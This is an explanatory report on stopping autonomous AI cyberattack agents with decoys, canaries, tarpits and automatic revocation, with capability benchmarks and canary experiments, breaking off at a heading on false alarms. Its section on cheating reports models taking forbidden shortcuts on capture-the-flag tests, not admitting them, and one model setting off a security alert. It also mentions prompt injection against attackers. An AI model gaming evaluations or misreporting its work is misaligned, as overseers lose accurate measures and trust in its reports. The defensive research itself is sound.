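# Stopping autonomous AI attackers while they work: decoys, tripwires, delays and cut-offs

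## What does it mean to interrupt an attacking AI agent?

An attack agent is a language model that plans and carries out a cyberattack by calling tools and reading the results, without a person approving each step. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the tools, a memory and a budget. Interrupting an attack agent means keeping it from reaching its objective while the attack is under way, by cutting it off, diverting it, delaying it or making it give up.

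Most security work consists of finding and patching flaws before an attacker arrives, but a fast AI attacker may leave defenders no time to do that. ARTEX, an open-source attack framework built from several cooperating agents, appeared in July 2026. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* that criminals and spies were using it by late August, and that they sometimes gained privileged access within hours of first targeting a victim.

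### The agent's loop

Attack agents run in a loop, which *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026) describes as thought, action and observation. The model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. The reasoning, actions and results accumulate as a record in the model's prompt. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, limits the record's length.

*Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) divides the same loop among several components. The model is the orchestrator, which writes the plan and tracks progress. An executor runs the commands and returns their output, any error messages, a code showing whether each command finished normally, and any visible side effects. A validator compares this evidence with a success criterion and decides whether the agent continues, retries, submits its result or halts. The validator can be wrong, because it uses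 the same evidence as the rest of the system and nobody outside has checked the result.

All of that evidence comes from the target, or from tools pointed at it. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes what each side can see. The agent reaches the target only through the interfaces the target exposes. It cannot see the target's source code, configuration or logs, so it has to infer the target's state from the responses it gets. The defender cannot see the agent's prompt or reasoning, but it sees the agent's requests and controls the responses, which it can use to influence the agent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which rely so heavily on the text they observe that a defender can redirect one without touching the model itself.

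Defenders have only limited influence over an attacking agent through the target's responses. The agent also draws on its model's training and its operator's instructions, which the defender doesn't control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may abandon a path when the responses look implausible or contradict earlier ones. An agent that has already stolen internal documents can also check the target's responses against them.

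### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion takes many turns of the loop. The standard description of its course is the "kill chain" of Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, which drew on intrusions that the defence company Lockheed Martin had seen between 2004 and 2010. It has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, or researching and choosing a target
2. weaponization, or packaging an exploit so that it can travel
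3. delivery to the target
4. exploitation, when the attacker's code first runs
5. installation of a back door that preserves access
6. command and control, a channel back to the attacker
7. actions on objectives, which usually means stealing data

Many defenders now use MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue instead of the kill chain. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, describe ATT&CK as a broad matrix of attacker behaviour and the kill chain as a linear sequence. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for enterprise networks, with new entries for AI-enabled techniques.

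The older model is still useful for its argument that an attacker has to get through every stage, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain", as Hutchins and colleagues put it. That holds for a single attempt. Their example follows one group of attackers through three attempts, in December, March and June, with the defenders improving their systems in between. An attack agent can try again on the next turn of its loop, using what it observed from the failure to plan its next move. Breaking the chain once may therefore not interrupt the agent for long.

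### Ways to interrupt

A defender can refuse the agent access, revoke access it already has, divert it, slow it, exhaust its budget, or lead it to stop itself.

Patches, passwords and firewall rules refuse access. They work even if the defender doesn't know who is attacking, but the agent learns from each refusal where not to look. Revocation means withdrawing a client's access or invalidating a credential, for instance by closing a session or cancelling a stolen password. It can end an attack outright, but the defender first has to work out which client is the attacker.

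Diversion relies on decoys, which are fake assets with no legitimate use. A honeypot is a decoy system or service that an attacker can interact with, and Bridges and colleagues date its use in security to at least the 1980s. It is useful as an alarm because, as Rowe explains in *Cyber Deception*, it has no job except to be a decoy, so any contact from anyone but its administrators is either scanning or an attack. Designers have long had to trade safety against realism. A low-interaction honeypot simulates a few responses and carries little risk, but a skilled attacker will probably recognize it as fake. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system, so it is more convincing but needs more upkeep and carries more risk.

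A honeytoken, or canary, is a decoy as small as a single credential, file or record, and its use raises an alert. In 2013 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to password files. Their scheme stores several false passwords, "honeywords", beside each user's real one, so a thief who steals the file and logs in with a false password reveals the theft. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) separates the decoy from the "captor", the part that logs the access and raises the alarm. This distinction matters because a convincing fake password protects very little if nothing monitors its use.

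Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran a deception pilot with 121 organisations and found that the industry uses terms inconsistently, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reported. The NCSC calls honeytokens and similar alarms "tripwires", according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*.

A tarpit is a service that slows an attacker by answering slowly or without end. The classic example is LaBrea, which the programmer Tom Liston wrote in 2001 after the Code Red worm. In *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, he calls it a "sticky honeypot". The program watches a network for requests to addresses that no machine answers, takes over those addresses, and replies in a way that leaves the connecting machine stuck. In a September 2001 news story, HITB's *tarpit traps worms*, Liston said he had given up on stopping worms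 and turned to "just slowing them down". Some of the worms he had caught by then had been stuck for over a week. eWeek's *LaBrea Makes Life Sticky for Net Worms* explained that a worm held on one connection cannot go on to scan and infect other machines. Unlike a worm, which follows a fixed program, an agent that notices it is waiting can plan to do something else.

Rate limiting, which caps how many requests a client may make in a given time, also slows an attacker. It applies to every client, including legitimate ones, whereas a tarpit on unused addresses should catch only clients that have no good reason to connect to them.

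Exhausting an agent's budget overlaps with slowing it, but the two use up different resources. A silent connection takes up the agent's time but almost no computation. A maze of plausible fake pages costs the operator money, since they pay for the text the model reads and writes, and it also fills the model's context window. Bridges and colleagues use the term "denial-of-wallet" for attacks on the operator's bill.

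The remaining option is to lead the agent to stop itself. Rowe describes the older form, "deception for discouragement", in which the defender tries to persuade attackers that a site holds nothing of value or is too well defended to be worth the trouble. If the agent runs on a language model, the defender can also plant text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection) or that prompts it to refuse the task.

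Different kinds of attackers respond differently to discouragement. Rowe observes that criminals' automated attacks generally retreat when a site does not match expectations, because their plans are inflexible and there are many easier targets. Spies and saboteurs persist, and some sophisticated attackers treat a strong defence as a sign that the target is valuable. An attack agent fits neither description well because it is automated but can replan. Bridges and colleagues place agents in a separate tier between scripted bots and humans. They argue that honeypots run by language models suit this tier best, because bots are too crude to justify the expense and skilled people are too hard to fool.

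### Detecting, containing and halting

Studies of these measures differ in whether they count detecting, containing or halting an attack as success. Detection alone makes the defender aware of the attack but does not stop it. Containment lets the attack continue where it cannot harm the real system. The defender has halted the attack only when the agent has lost its access, run out of budget or given up.

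Containing an agent is a form of interruption, since the agent does not reach its objective. Detection alone does not interrupt an attack, because a person or program must still act on the tripwire's alarm in time. Hutchins and colleagues list "detect" separately from deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy in a table of defensive actions, with tarpits under "degrade" and honeypots under "deceive". They also point out that an alarm at one stage implies that the earlier stages have already succeeded. Delay is harder to classify, because an hour's delay does not stop an attack by itself but may give someone time to read the alert and cut the connection.

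Experiments usually measure real compromise, which means a verified success against the genuine system rather than a decoy or copy. This measure can show that a defence protected the target, but not how. Roh and colleagues sent detected agents to an isolated clone of the application, and they acknowledge that their defence "moved a working exploit rather than stopping it". The application's owner is safe in that case, but the exploit still works, and the agent's operator could use it against someone else.

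### What decoys do to human attackers

Experiments on people provide a baseline. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment in which more than 130 professional red-teamers, people whom organisations pay to attack their networks, attacked a simulated company network of 50 machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but on which every exploit failed. They also told some participants, in a single sentence, that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups covering every combination of decoys and warning.

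*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the participants. They reported an average of 8.4 successful exploits with neither decoys nor warning, 4.8 with the warning alone, 2.3 with decoys alone and 1.9 with both. When decoys were present, 52% of the commands that contained a network address included a decoy's address. Six participants who faced decoys stole valuable files, compared with 13 who faced none, a difference just short of statistical significance.

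The warning by itself made no statistically significant difference, though some people on the network without decoys blamed their failures on deception that was not there. Warned participants took longer to aim at their first real machine, averaging 174.6 minutes against 128.6 for unwarned participants, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = .072). They also touched their first decoy sooner, after about 12 minutes rather than 21, and the researchers suspect that they were looking for the deception.

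The warning seems to have mattered most when combined with decoys. Attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-publicised Windows exploit, on real machines triggered an average of about 3.8 intrusion alerts per participant without decoys, 2.9 with decoys alone, and 0.87 with both decoys and the warning.

Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." Everyone who faced decoys set off at least one decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit on a real machine. No defenders were on duty to respond, so the alerts stopped nobody, and the study is evidence about detection and delay. Participants also had only one day for work that more than half of them said normally takes a week or longer, and they faced no consequences if caught.

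Smaller studies found similar effects. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on the attacked machines kept participants from completing a data-theft task. In *'It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You'*, Reeves and Ashenden asked ten offensive-security professionals to plan a route across a map of a network, then told them that it contained decoys. Four could no longer name a specific path, and the other six tended to choose longer ones. Yet 90% of the organisations in the British pilot preferred not to advertise their decoys, which may be a mistake if these results hold outside the laboratory.

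Some of this should carry over to AI agents, because any attacker takes longer to search a network with twice as many machines. The rest seems to work through confusion, frustration and reluctance to abandon work already done, and only experiments can show whether models behave in similar ways.

Kahlhofer and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 47 people (35 security professionals and 12 hacking-competition players). It contained excerpts of the kind an attacker would see, such as file listings and web-server responses. Participants marked the lines they would try to exploit and the lines they thought were traps. They fell for traps in 37% of their answers and recognised them in 15%. They also marked traps in 9% of answers about excerpts that contained none.

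To find out whether traps protect real weaknesses, the researchers showed each person the same weakness with and without a trap nearby. Adding the trap made people about 22% less likely, on average, to mark the real weakness, so for every 100 people who would have marked it without the trap, about 78 still did. The reduction was statistically significant for the five types of trap combined, but for only two of them individually, with reductions of 32% and 27%.

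The traps seem more likely to have worked by distracting people than by being the most tempting target. When people marked both a trap and some other line to exploit, they put the trap first only 36% of the time. However, a questionnaire can show only what people say they would attack, and they faced no penalty for a wrong mark. Researchers have since asked language models similar questions, and the models' answers can be compared with what agents do in a live attack.

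## How capable are attack agents, and do the tests include a defender?

To judge whether a defence stops attack agents, researchers need to know how often the agents succeed unopposed. Most published figures come from tests that resemble capture-the-flag competitions, in which hackers break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Agents have improved quickly on these tests, and by December 2026 two models had taken over a well-secured simulated company network without human help. Nobody was defending that network, and most other tests also leave out defenders.

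### How the tests work

The testers set up a vulnerable system in an isolated environment and hide a flag where only a successful attacker could read it. They give the agent an objective, tools and a starting address. The agent runs its loop until it submits the flag or reaches a limit on turns, time or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A program checks the flag, so nobody has to judge how good the attack was.

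Some tests replace the flag with a graded impact, meaning that the program checks what the attack did to the target. CVE-Bench, which Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) introduced in *CVE-Bench*, works this way. Its 40 tasks reproduce real flaws in open-source web applications, such as WordPress plugins. All of the flaws come from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which rates them "critical", at least 9 on a ten-point scale of severity. The agent succeeds if it achieves any one of eight impacts:

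- taking the site offline
- reading files on the server
- creating a file on the server
- reading a secret database table
- altering the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising an ordinary user's privileges
- making the server send a request to a forbidden address

The researchers also wrote their own working exploit for every task to make sure it could be solved. Each exploit typically took 5 to 24 hours.

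The agents faced each task in two settings. In the "zero-day" setting they knew only the application's address and the list of goals. In the "one-day" setting they also had the public description of the flaw, as a real attacker would soon after its publication. Each agent had 30 turns per attempt and five attempts per task, at an average cost of $0.60 to $1.70.

Testers often report results as pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt would therefore have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The formula holds only if testers restore the target between attempts, because otherwise a later attempt could build on an earlier one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within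 reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by building on a different model's progress.

Pass@k also does not penalize failed attempts. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a real defender might notice the first failed attempt and fix the vulnerability before the second.

The first CVE-Bench scores were low. Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of agent, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, but reported the best result inconsistently. In the abstract, the maximum is 13% of the flaws. In the results section, it is 13% when agents had no description of the flaw (the zero-day setting) and 25% when they had one (the one-day setting). One agent did better without the description because it found easier flaws than the ones the researchers had in mind.

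By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting 90% for its GPT-5.3-Codex, according to a list of published scores in *CyberEvolver* (2026). That score is for the original version of the benchmark. After auditors found problems with its grading, the maintainers corrected them in two later versions, so scores are not directly comparable across versions. Even so, the increase is so large that the test can now do little to distinguish the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on the general pattern: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

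### From single flaws to whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, has run into the same problem. Its suite of short capture-the-flag tasks has four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any expert-level task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

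AISI also estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. They solved nearly all of the suite's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the suite could no longer measure their limits.

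Short tasks test skills one at a time, but an intruder has to chain many steps across several machines. AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure this ability. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gave 14.

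With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. A newer version soon finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10.

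These scores depend heavily on the token budget. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no particular skill from the operator. A low score may therefore mean only that the budget was too small. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable Chinese model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

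DeepSeek V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it privately. AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tasks. The developer of a closed model can ban a user during an attack, but nobody can cut off a downloaded copy from outside, so the target's defender has to stop the agent alone.

The strongest result so far is on Zero Energy, which *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as AISI's hardest range to date. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps to resemble the network of a firm doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security settings and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. The agents started on a machine with access to the network but no credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows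 systems.

On AISI's hardened cyber range, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 completed runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing (Thesis9, 2026, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*).

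AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public versions will agree to do. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Nobody knows how much longer the attack would have taken otherwise.

### Which tests include a defender

Zhu and colleagues describe no firewall, security monitoring or staff in CVE-Bench. A program checks each application throughout the attack, but only to record whether the agent has succeeded. AISI says its first two ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models face no penalty for actions that would set off alerts. It therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" systems that an attacker has already entered.

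*PACEbench* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds an automated defence. In some of its tasks, all traffic between the agent and the application must pass through a web application firewall, a filter that inspects each request and blocks suspicious ones. The firewalls are products that real companies use. Each protects an application with a single, simple, well-known flaw, so that getting past the firewall is the main difficulty. No model solved any of these tasks.

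In October 2025, Liu and colleagues concluded that the best agents of the time could not bypass modern firewalls. Agents improved rapidly in 2026, so the result may no longer hold. These firewalls also apply the same rules however long an attack lasts, so an agent can keep trying until its budget runs out.

Zero Energy is a partly defended network. Zorz lists automatic protection software on its machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators. The network had no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's alerts around the clock, and no person or AI system responded to incidents. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that isolates credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation. The agents had to get past the remaining protections, but nobody closed their sessions, cancelled a stolen password or disconnected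 a machine. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, it said that future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time incident response, but Zero Energy does not yet include incident response.

Tests with a defender who acts during the attack are rarer, although RAND has called for them. In *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, reports testing attack agents against an automated defender that closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. This is the company's account of its own technology, and the range is too wide to support a general estimate. The results do suggest that an active defender can greatly change the outcome, but may not be enough in some networks.

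### What a success rate without a defender can show

A high success rate on an undefended target shows that the agent can find and exploit the target's weaknesses, given the access and budget it had. Such tests also allow fair comparisons between models, since every model faces the same target. The agent will be able to exploit similar flaws elsewhere, so defenders can protect their systems only by removing those flaws or interrupting the attack.

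The same rate cannot predict how often the agent would succeed against a network that somebody is watching. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent always completes the 32 steps of The Last Ones when left alone, and that a defender has a 5% chance at each step of noticing it and cutting it off. The agent would then finish only about 19% of the time. But if it could make up to ten attempts against a defender who learned nothing from the earlier ones, it would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. The outcome depends on how quickly defenders act and what they change between attempts, which a test without defenders cannot measure.

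The duration of a run is only slightly more informative. A five-hour run could leave a security team hours to respond or only ten minutes, depending on when the first alert came. To measure how much time a defender would have, testers would need to record when the agent first did something that a typical alarm would catch.

Agents might also behave differently if being detected had consequences. An agent that isn't penalized for setting off alerts has no reason to avoid them, so a noisy attack in a test does not prove that the model can't attack quietly. An agent may become quieter when it expects deception, as the warned red-teamers in the Tularosa study did among decoys, though this might slow it down. AISI's ranges give agents no reason to be quiet.

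### When models cheat on the tests

Scores can also mislead when models cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined tried to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

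The analysis covered five models, with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as 14.1%, or about 67 runs. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating. This monitor misses some cases, so the true rates may be higher. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

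Undetected cheating makes agents look more capable than they are, because a model that reaches the flag by a forbidden shortcut gets credit for an attack it did not carry out. AISI says it checks the records of its published evaluations by hand and knows of no cheating that inflated those scores, but it cannot rule out cheating it failed to notice. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI says cheating significantly affected an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

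In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert in AISI's own systems. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

Cheating is a particular problem for experiments on interrupting attacks. An agent that gets the flag without attacking the target in the intended way may never encounter the decoy or tripwire being tested, in which case researchers can't tell from its success whether the defence works. They can catch this only by checking how the agent got the flag.

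## Can a tripwire cut an agent off before it succeeds?

Whether a defender can act on a tripwire's alarm in time depends on three durations. Suppose that the first alert comes d minutes into the attack, that the defender then needs r minutes to cut the agent off, and that the agent needs t minutes to reach its objective. The defender is in time if

d + r < t

The defender's lead is t − d, the time between the alert (d) and the agent reaching its objective (t), and the response has to take less time than that. If the agent never touches a tripwire, there is no alert to respond to, so a fast response doesn't help.

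t depends on what the defender wants to prevent. An agent might copy a password in the first minute and take over the whole account in the fifteenth. Cutting it off in the tenth minute would prevent the takeover, but the agent's operator would still have the password.

### How much warning canaries give

In June 2026, Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, measured the lead by having ten leading models attack a live account on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Tracebit's July follow-up, *Context Bombs* (2026), describes the company's test account, which holds about 300 resources, such as databases and stored secrets, with names and settings that resemble a real company's. Deliberate configuration mistakes open ten routes of attack. The agent starts with keys to an identity with few permissions. In the July tests, Tracebit told the agent to explore the account fully, do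 as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible.

Brucato (2026) reports in *Webinar* that, across 951 attack runs, agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator access. In 95.9% of the runs where the agent gained that access, it touched a canary before its first critical action, with a median lead of 8 minutes. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes the 14 minutes slightly differently, as the average time the top models took to reach a critical action.

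The median lead was eight minutes, so a security team that always took eight minutes to respond would have been too late in roughly half of the successful attacks. In the 4.1% of successful attacks with no early alert, even an instant response to the canary would have come too late.

Tracebit reports a median of less than two minutes to the first canary touch. Subtracting that from 14 minutes suggests a lead of about 12 minutes rather than 8, but the 14 minutes is an average, which a few slow runs can raise a lot without changing the median lead.

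Tracebit reports 951 attack runs in total for the study, but a footnote gives 599 scored runs across ten models and four conditions. The counts can both be correct if Tracebit scored only 599 of the 951 runs. It may have excluded the others under a rule like the one in its July follow-up, which dropped runs that failed for unrelated reasons, such as a model being unavailable. The 95.9% figure covers only the agents that gained administrator access, so neither count is its denominator.

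Tracebit had a commercial stake in the result. When it announced the study, it called AI attackers "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", because its canaries had been designed to deceive people. The test account was also its own. Agents that explore an account fully are likely to run into canaries, but an agent with a narrower task might touch fewer of them.

### What happened when agents expected deception

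When the researchers warned the agent that it might face deception, the share of runs ending in full compromise (administrator access plus a lasting foothold in the account) fell from 20% to 3%. A warning alone had no significant effect on people in the Tularosa study, but the two experiments measured success differently, so the comparison is rough.

Art (2026) reports in *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos*, a newsletter from the monitoring company Datadog, that warned agents still set off canaries. The warning reduced the damage, but agents still triggered the alarms, so the alarms remained useful.

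Cox points out that defenders can't use this method directly because they don't write the attacker's prompt. An organisation could publicise its use of decoys, and an agent might read about them while researching its target. But a model may give less weight to a claim on the target's website than to a warning from its own operator, so the 3% figure doesn't show how well a public notice would work.

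### When the attack is faster than the response

Cox calls a lead of eight minutes "uncomfortably short", because the defender has to notice the alert, work out what is happening and contain the attack while the agent carries on. Newer agents may leave even less time. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) reported on 71 runs by seven models in an account with ordinary canaries. In 41 of those runs (58%), the agent reached at least one objective within five minutes. A team that needed five minutes to respond would have been too late in those 41 runs, even if every alert had come in the first second.

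Within the two-hour limit, 70 of the 71 runs reached an objective. The canaries could raise alerts, but the test had no defender to cut agents off. Tracebit treats the five-minute count as exploratory. It also counted nine kinds of objective, including access to protected data, so these times are not directly comparable with the 14 minutes agents took to gain administrator access in June. The company concluded that fast detection alone would probably not be enough as attackers improve.

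The alert itself can also come late. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of a modified copy of ARTEX in November. Every run touched a canary. The median time to the first touch was between about one and a half and four minutes for five of the six models, but 12 minutes 36 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, so a median for all models can hide a much slower alarm for one of them. In October's tests, with only ordinary canaries in place, Astra's entire runs averaged nine minutes. This doesn't show that Astra would have finished before the alarm in November, because the harness was different and the account also contained traps meant to slow agents down.

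In real attacks, t ranges from minutes to days. Tracebit cites a report by Google's incident responders about an attacker who took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in one case. Agents from an OpenAI test spent four days moving through the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*.

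An AI agent attacked a decoy in AWS's honeypot network for 12.7 minutes with almost no human help, Boero (2026) reported in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. The decoy imitated a server that connects AI models to outside tools. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, adds that the agent read the descriptions of these tools and picked out the one that supplied cloud credentials within 348 milliseconds. It had tested the credentials within ten seconds. They were fake, but real ones could have let the agent into an account before anyone had read an alert.

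Canaries can shorten the response by making an alert easier to understand. In one intrusion that Google investigated, an ARTEX agent produced 240 log events while trying to turn access to a database into control of the server. Somebody would have had to pick those events out from the rest of the logs, whereas a canary alert identifies the account that touched the decoy. A person still has to read the alert and decide what to do, which can easily take longer than an agent needs to use a stolen password.

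### Decoys beside the path and on it

The agent also has to touch a tripwire. Ghifiardi (2026) tested this in *Optional Traps*, using a mock web service that held invented records. The agent's goal was to export the records, which required a valid key, and a debugging page on the service leaked one.

Ghifiardi put decoys elsewhere on the service: a fake backup file containing a canary key, and a fake internal interface. In one of the two versions, the fake interface supplied endless further leads. The service would end the session if the agent used the canary key or touched decoys 12 times. A small model, with 9.7 billion parameters, attacked each version once. Both times, it read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records about a minute into the session. It made only six requests and never touched a decoy.

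The same model failed in a run without decoys. It found the real key, but kept requesting the export from the wrong address until its three minutes ran out. One run of each kind can't show how often agents ignore decoys, but it shows that an agent with a short route to its objective may never need to look at them. Tracebit's agents had a large account to explore, which may be why nearly all of the successful ones touched a canary.

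Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the agent was already looking. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model attacked the service 20 times in each of three conditions: the debugging page leaked the real key, was missing, or showed a canary key. If the agent used the canary key, the service revoked its access for 15 minutes.

| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|
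| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |
| Missing | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |
| Shows a canary key | 0 of 20 runs | 19 of 20 runs |

Removing the page was enough to prevent every theft. Replacing the real key with a canary key also prevented the thefts, because it closed the same weakness, and it let the service identify the attacker and cut it off. In the one run without a revocation, the agent read the bait but tried a key that the service did not recognise, then kept requesting a page that did not exist until it ran out of turns.

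Ghifiardi ran the conditions in sets of three with the same random seed, so each run with the leak had a matching run with the canary key. In all 20 pairs, the agent succeeded only with the leak. If the defence made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of all 20 differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)^20, or about two in a million. The missing page and the canary key gave the same result in every set. With only 20 runs, zero exports is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

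Ghifiardi concludes that prevention came from hardening and that deception's measurable benefit was detection. That is a fair reading of the results, but the experiment's design allowed no other outcome. With the page missing, exports had already fallen to zero, so a canary could not reduce them further. The service had only one planted weakness, and each agent had eight requests and 90 seconds to look for another. Real systems usually have weaknesses that their owners don't know about. An agent blocked from using one weakness can try others, and revoking its access early might then prevent a theft that hardening would miss.

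A larger experiment could test this by giving the target several weaknesses, closing only some of them, and comparing the results with and without revocation. It would also need stronger attackers, because Ghifiardi's models were small enough to run on the researcher's machine and their instructions included the relevant addresses. A more capable model might be less likely to use a key it found on a debugging page, or better at finding another way in.

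### Automatic revocation

If a program responds to the alert, r can fall from minutes to a fraction of a second. Ghifiardi measured this on Google's cloud with OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot. The attacker was simulated by a script that held a valid key to the records, so closing a leak would not have kept it out.

The attacker could use the records service until it logged in to the honeypot. The honeypot then alerted the gateway, a program that checked every request to the service, and the gateway revoked the attacker's access. The attacker's next request for the records failed even though the key was still valid. At most 303 milliseconds passed between the start of the login and the refusal. Meanwhile, all 100 requests from a legitimate client succeeded.

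This was a single measurement without a language model, although an earlier version of the gateway had taken 266 milliseconds. It shows how quickly software can act on an alert, but not how soon an AI attacker would trigger one. In Tracebit's June tests, the median time to the first canary touch was just under two minutes, so a third of a second would add almost nothing to d + r. With automatic revocation, the outcome depends mostly on whether the agent touches the tripwire before it reaches its objective.

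Automation also lets a false alert do harm before anyone checks it. An attacker might forge alerts to lock out legitimate users. Ghifiardi's system therefore accepted only digitally signed alerts from the honeypot's verified address. The gateway rejected alerts that were more than 30 seconds old or that it had already received. In the tests, it rejected a forged alert and a repeated one.

A simpler version blocks the attacker's network address. Schoenhentz (2026), in *We asked an AI to attack an Active Directory lab*, connected a honeypot from the company Trapster to a firewall. A short script read the honeypot's log and made the firewall block every address that appeared in an alert. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, then attacked a deliberately vulnerable Windows network containing the honeypot. The agent began by scanning the network, which set off the honeypot, and the firewall blocked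 the agent's address.

Trapster sells honeypots, and Schoenhentz describes only one attack. Without a comparison run, we can't tell how far the agent would have got with the honeypot switched off. Blocking by address can also affect innocent users because, as Ghifiardi notes, several clients may share an address.

Revocation is harder to use against a team of agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, five attackers with different roles worked alongside one legitimate agent, and each had its own signed identity. Three of the attackers used the canary key and lost their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service had shown it to them. The gateway refused their next 58 requests, but the other two attackers kept their access. None of the five exported any records, but all 90 export requests in that test went to an address that did not exist, so the agents would have failed even without a defence.

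In another test, the six agents shared one computer and managed only about five turns each in three minutes. The attackers ran out of time before using the bait, so they lost no access. They also stole nothing, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence that the defence had worked.

### False alarms from legitimate agents

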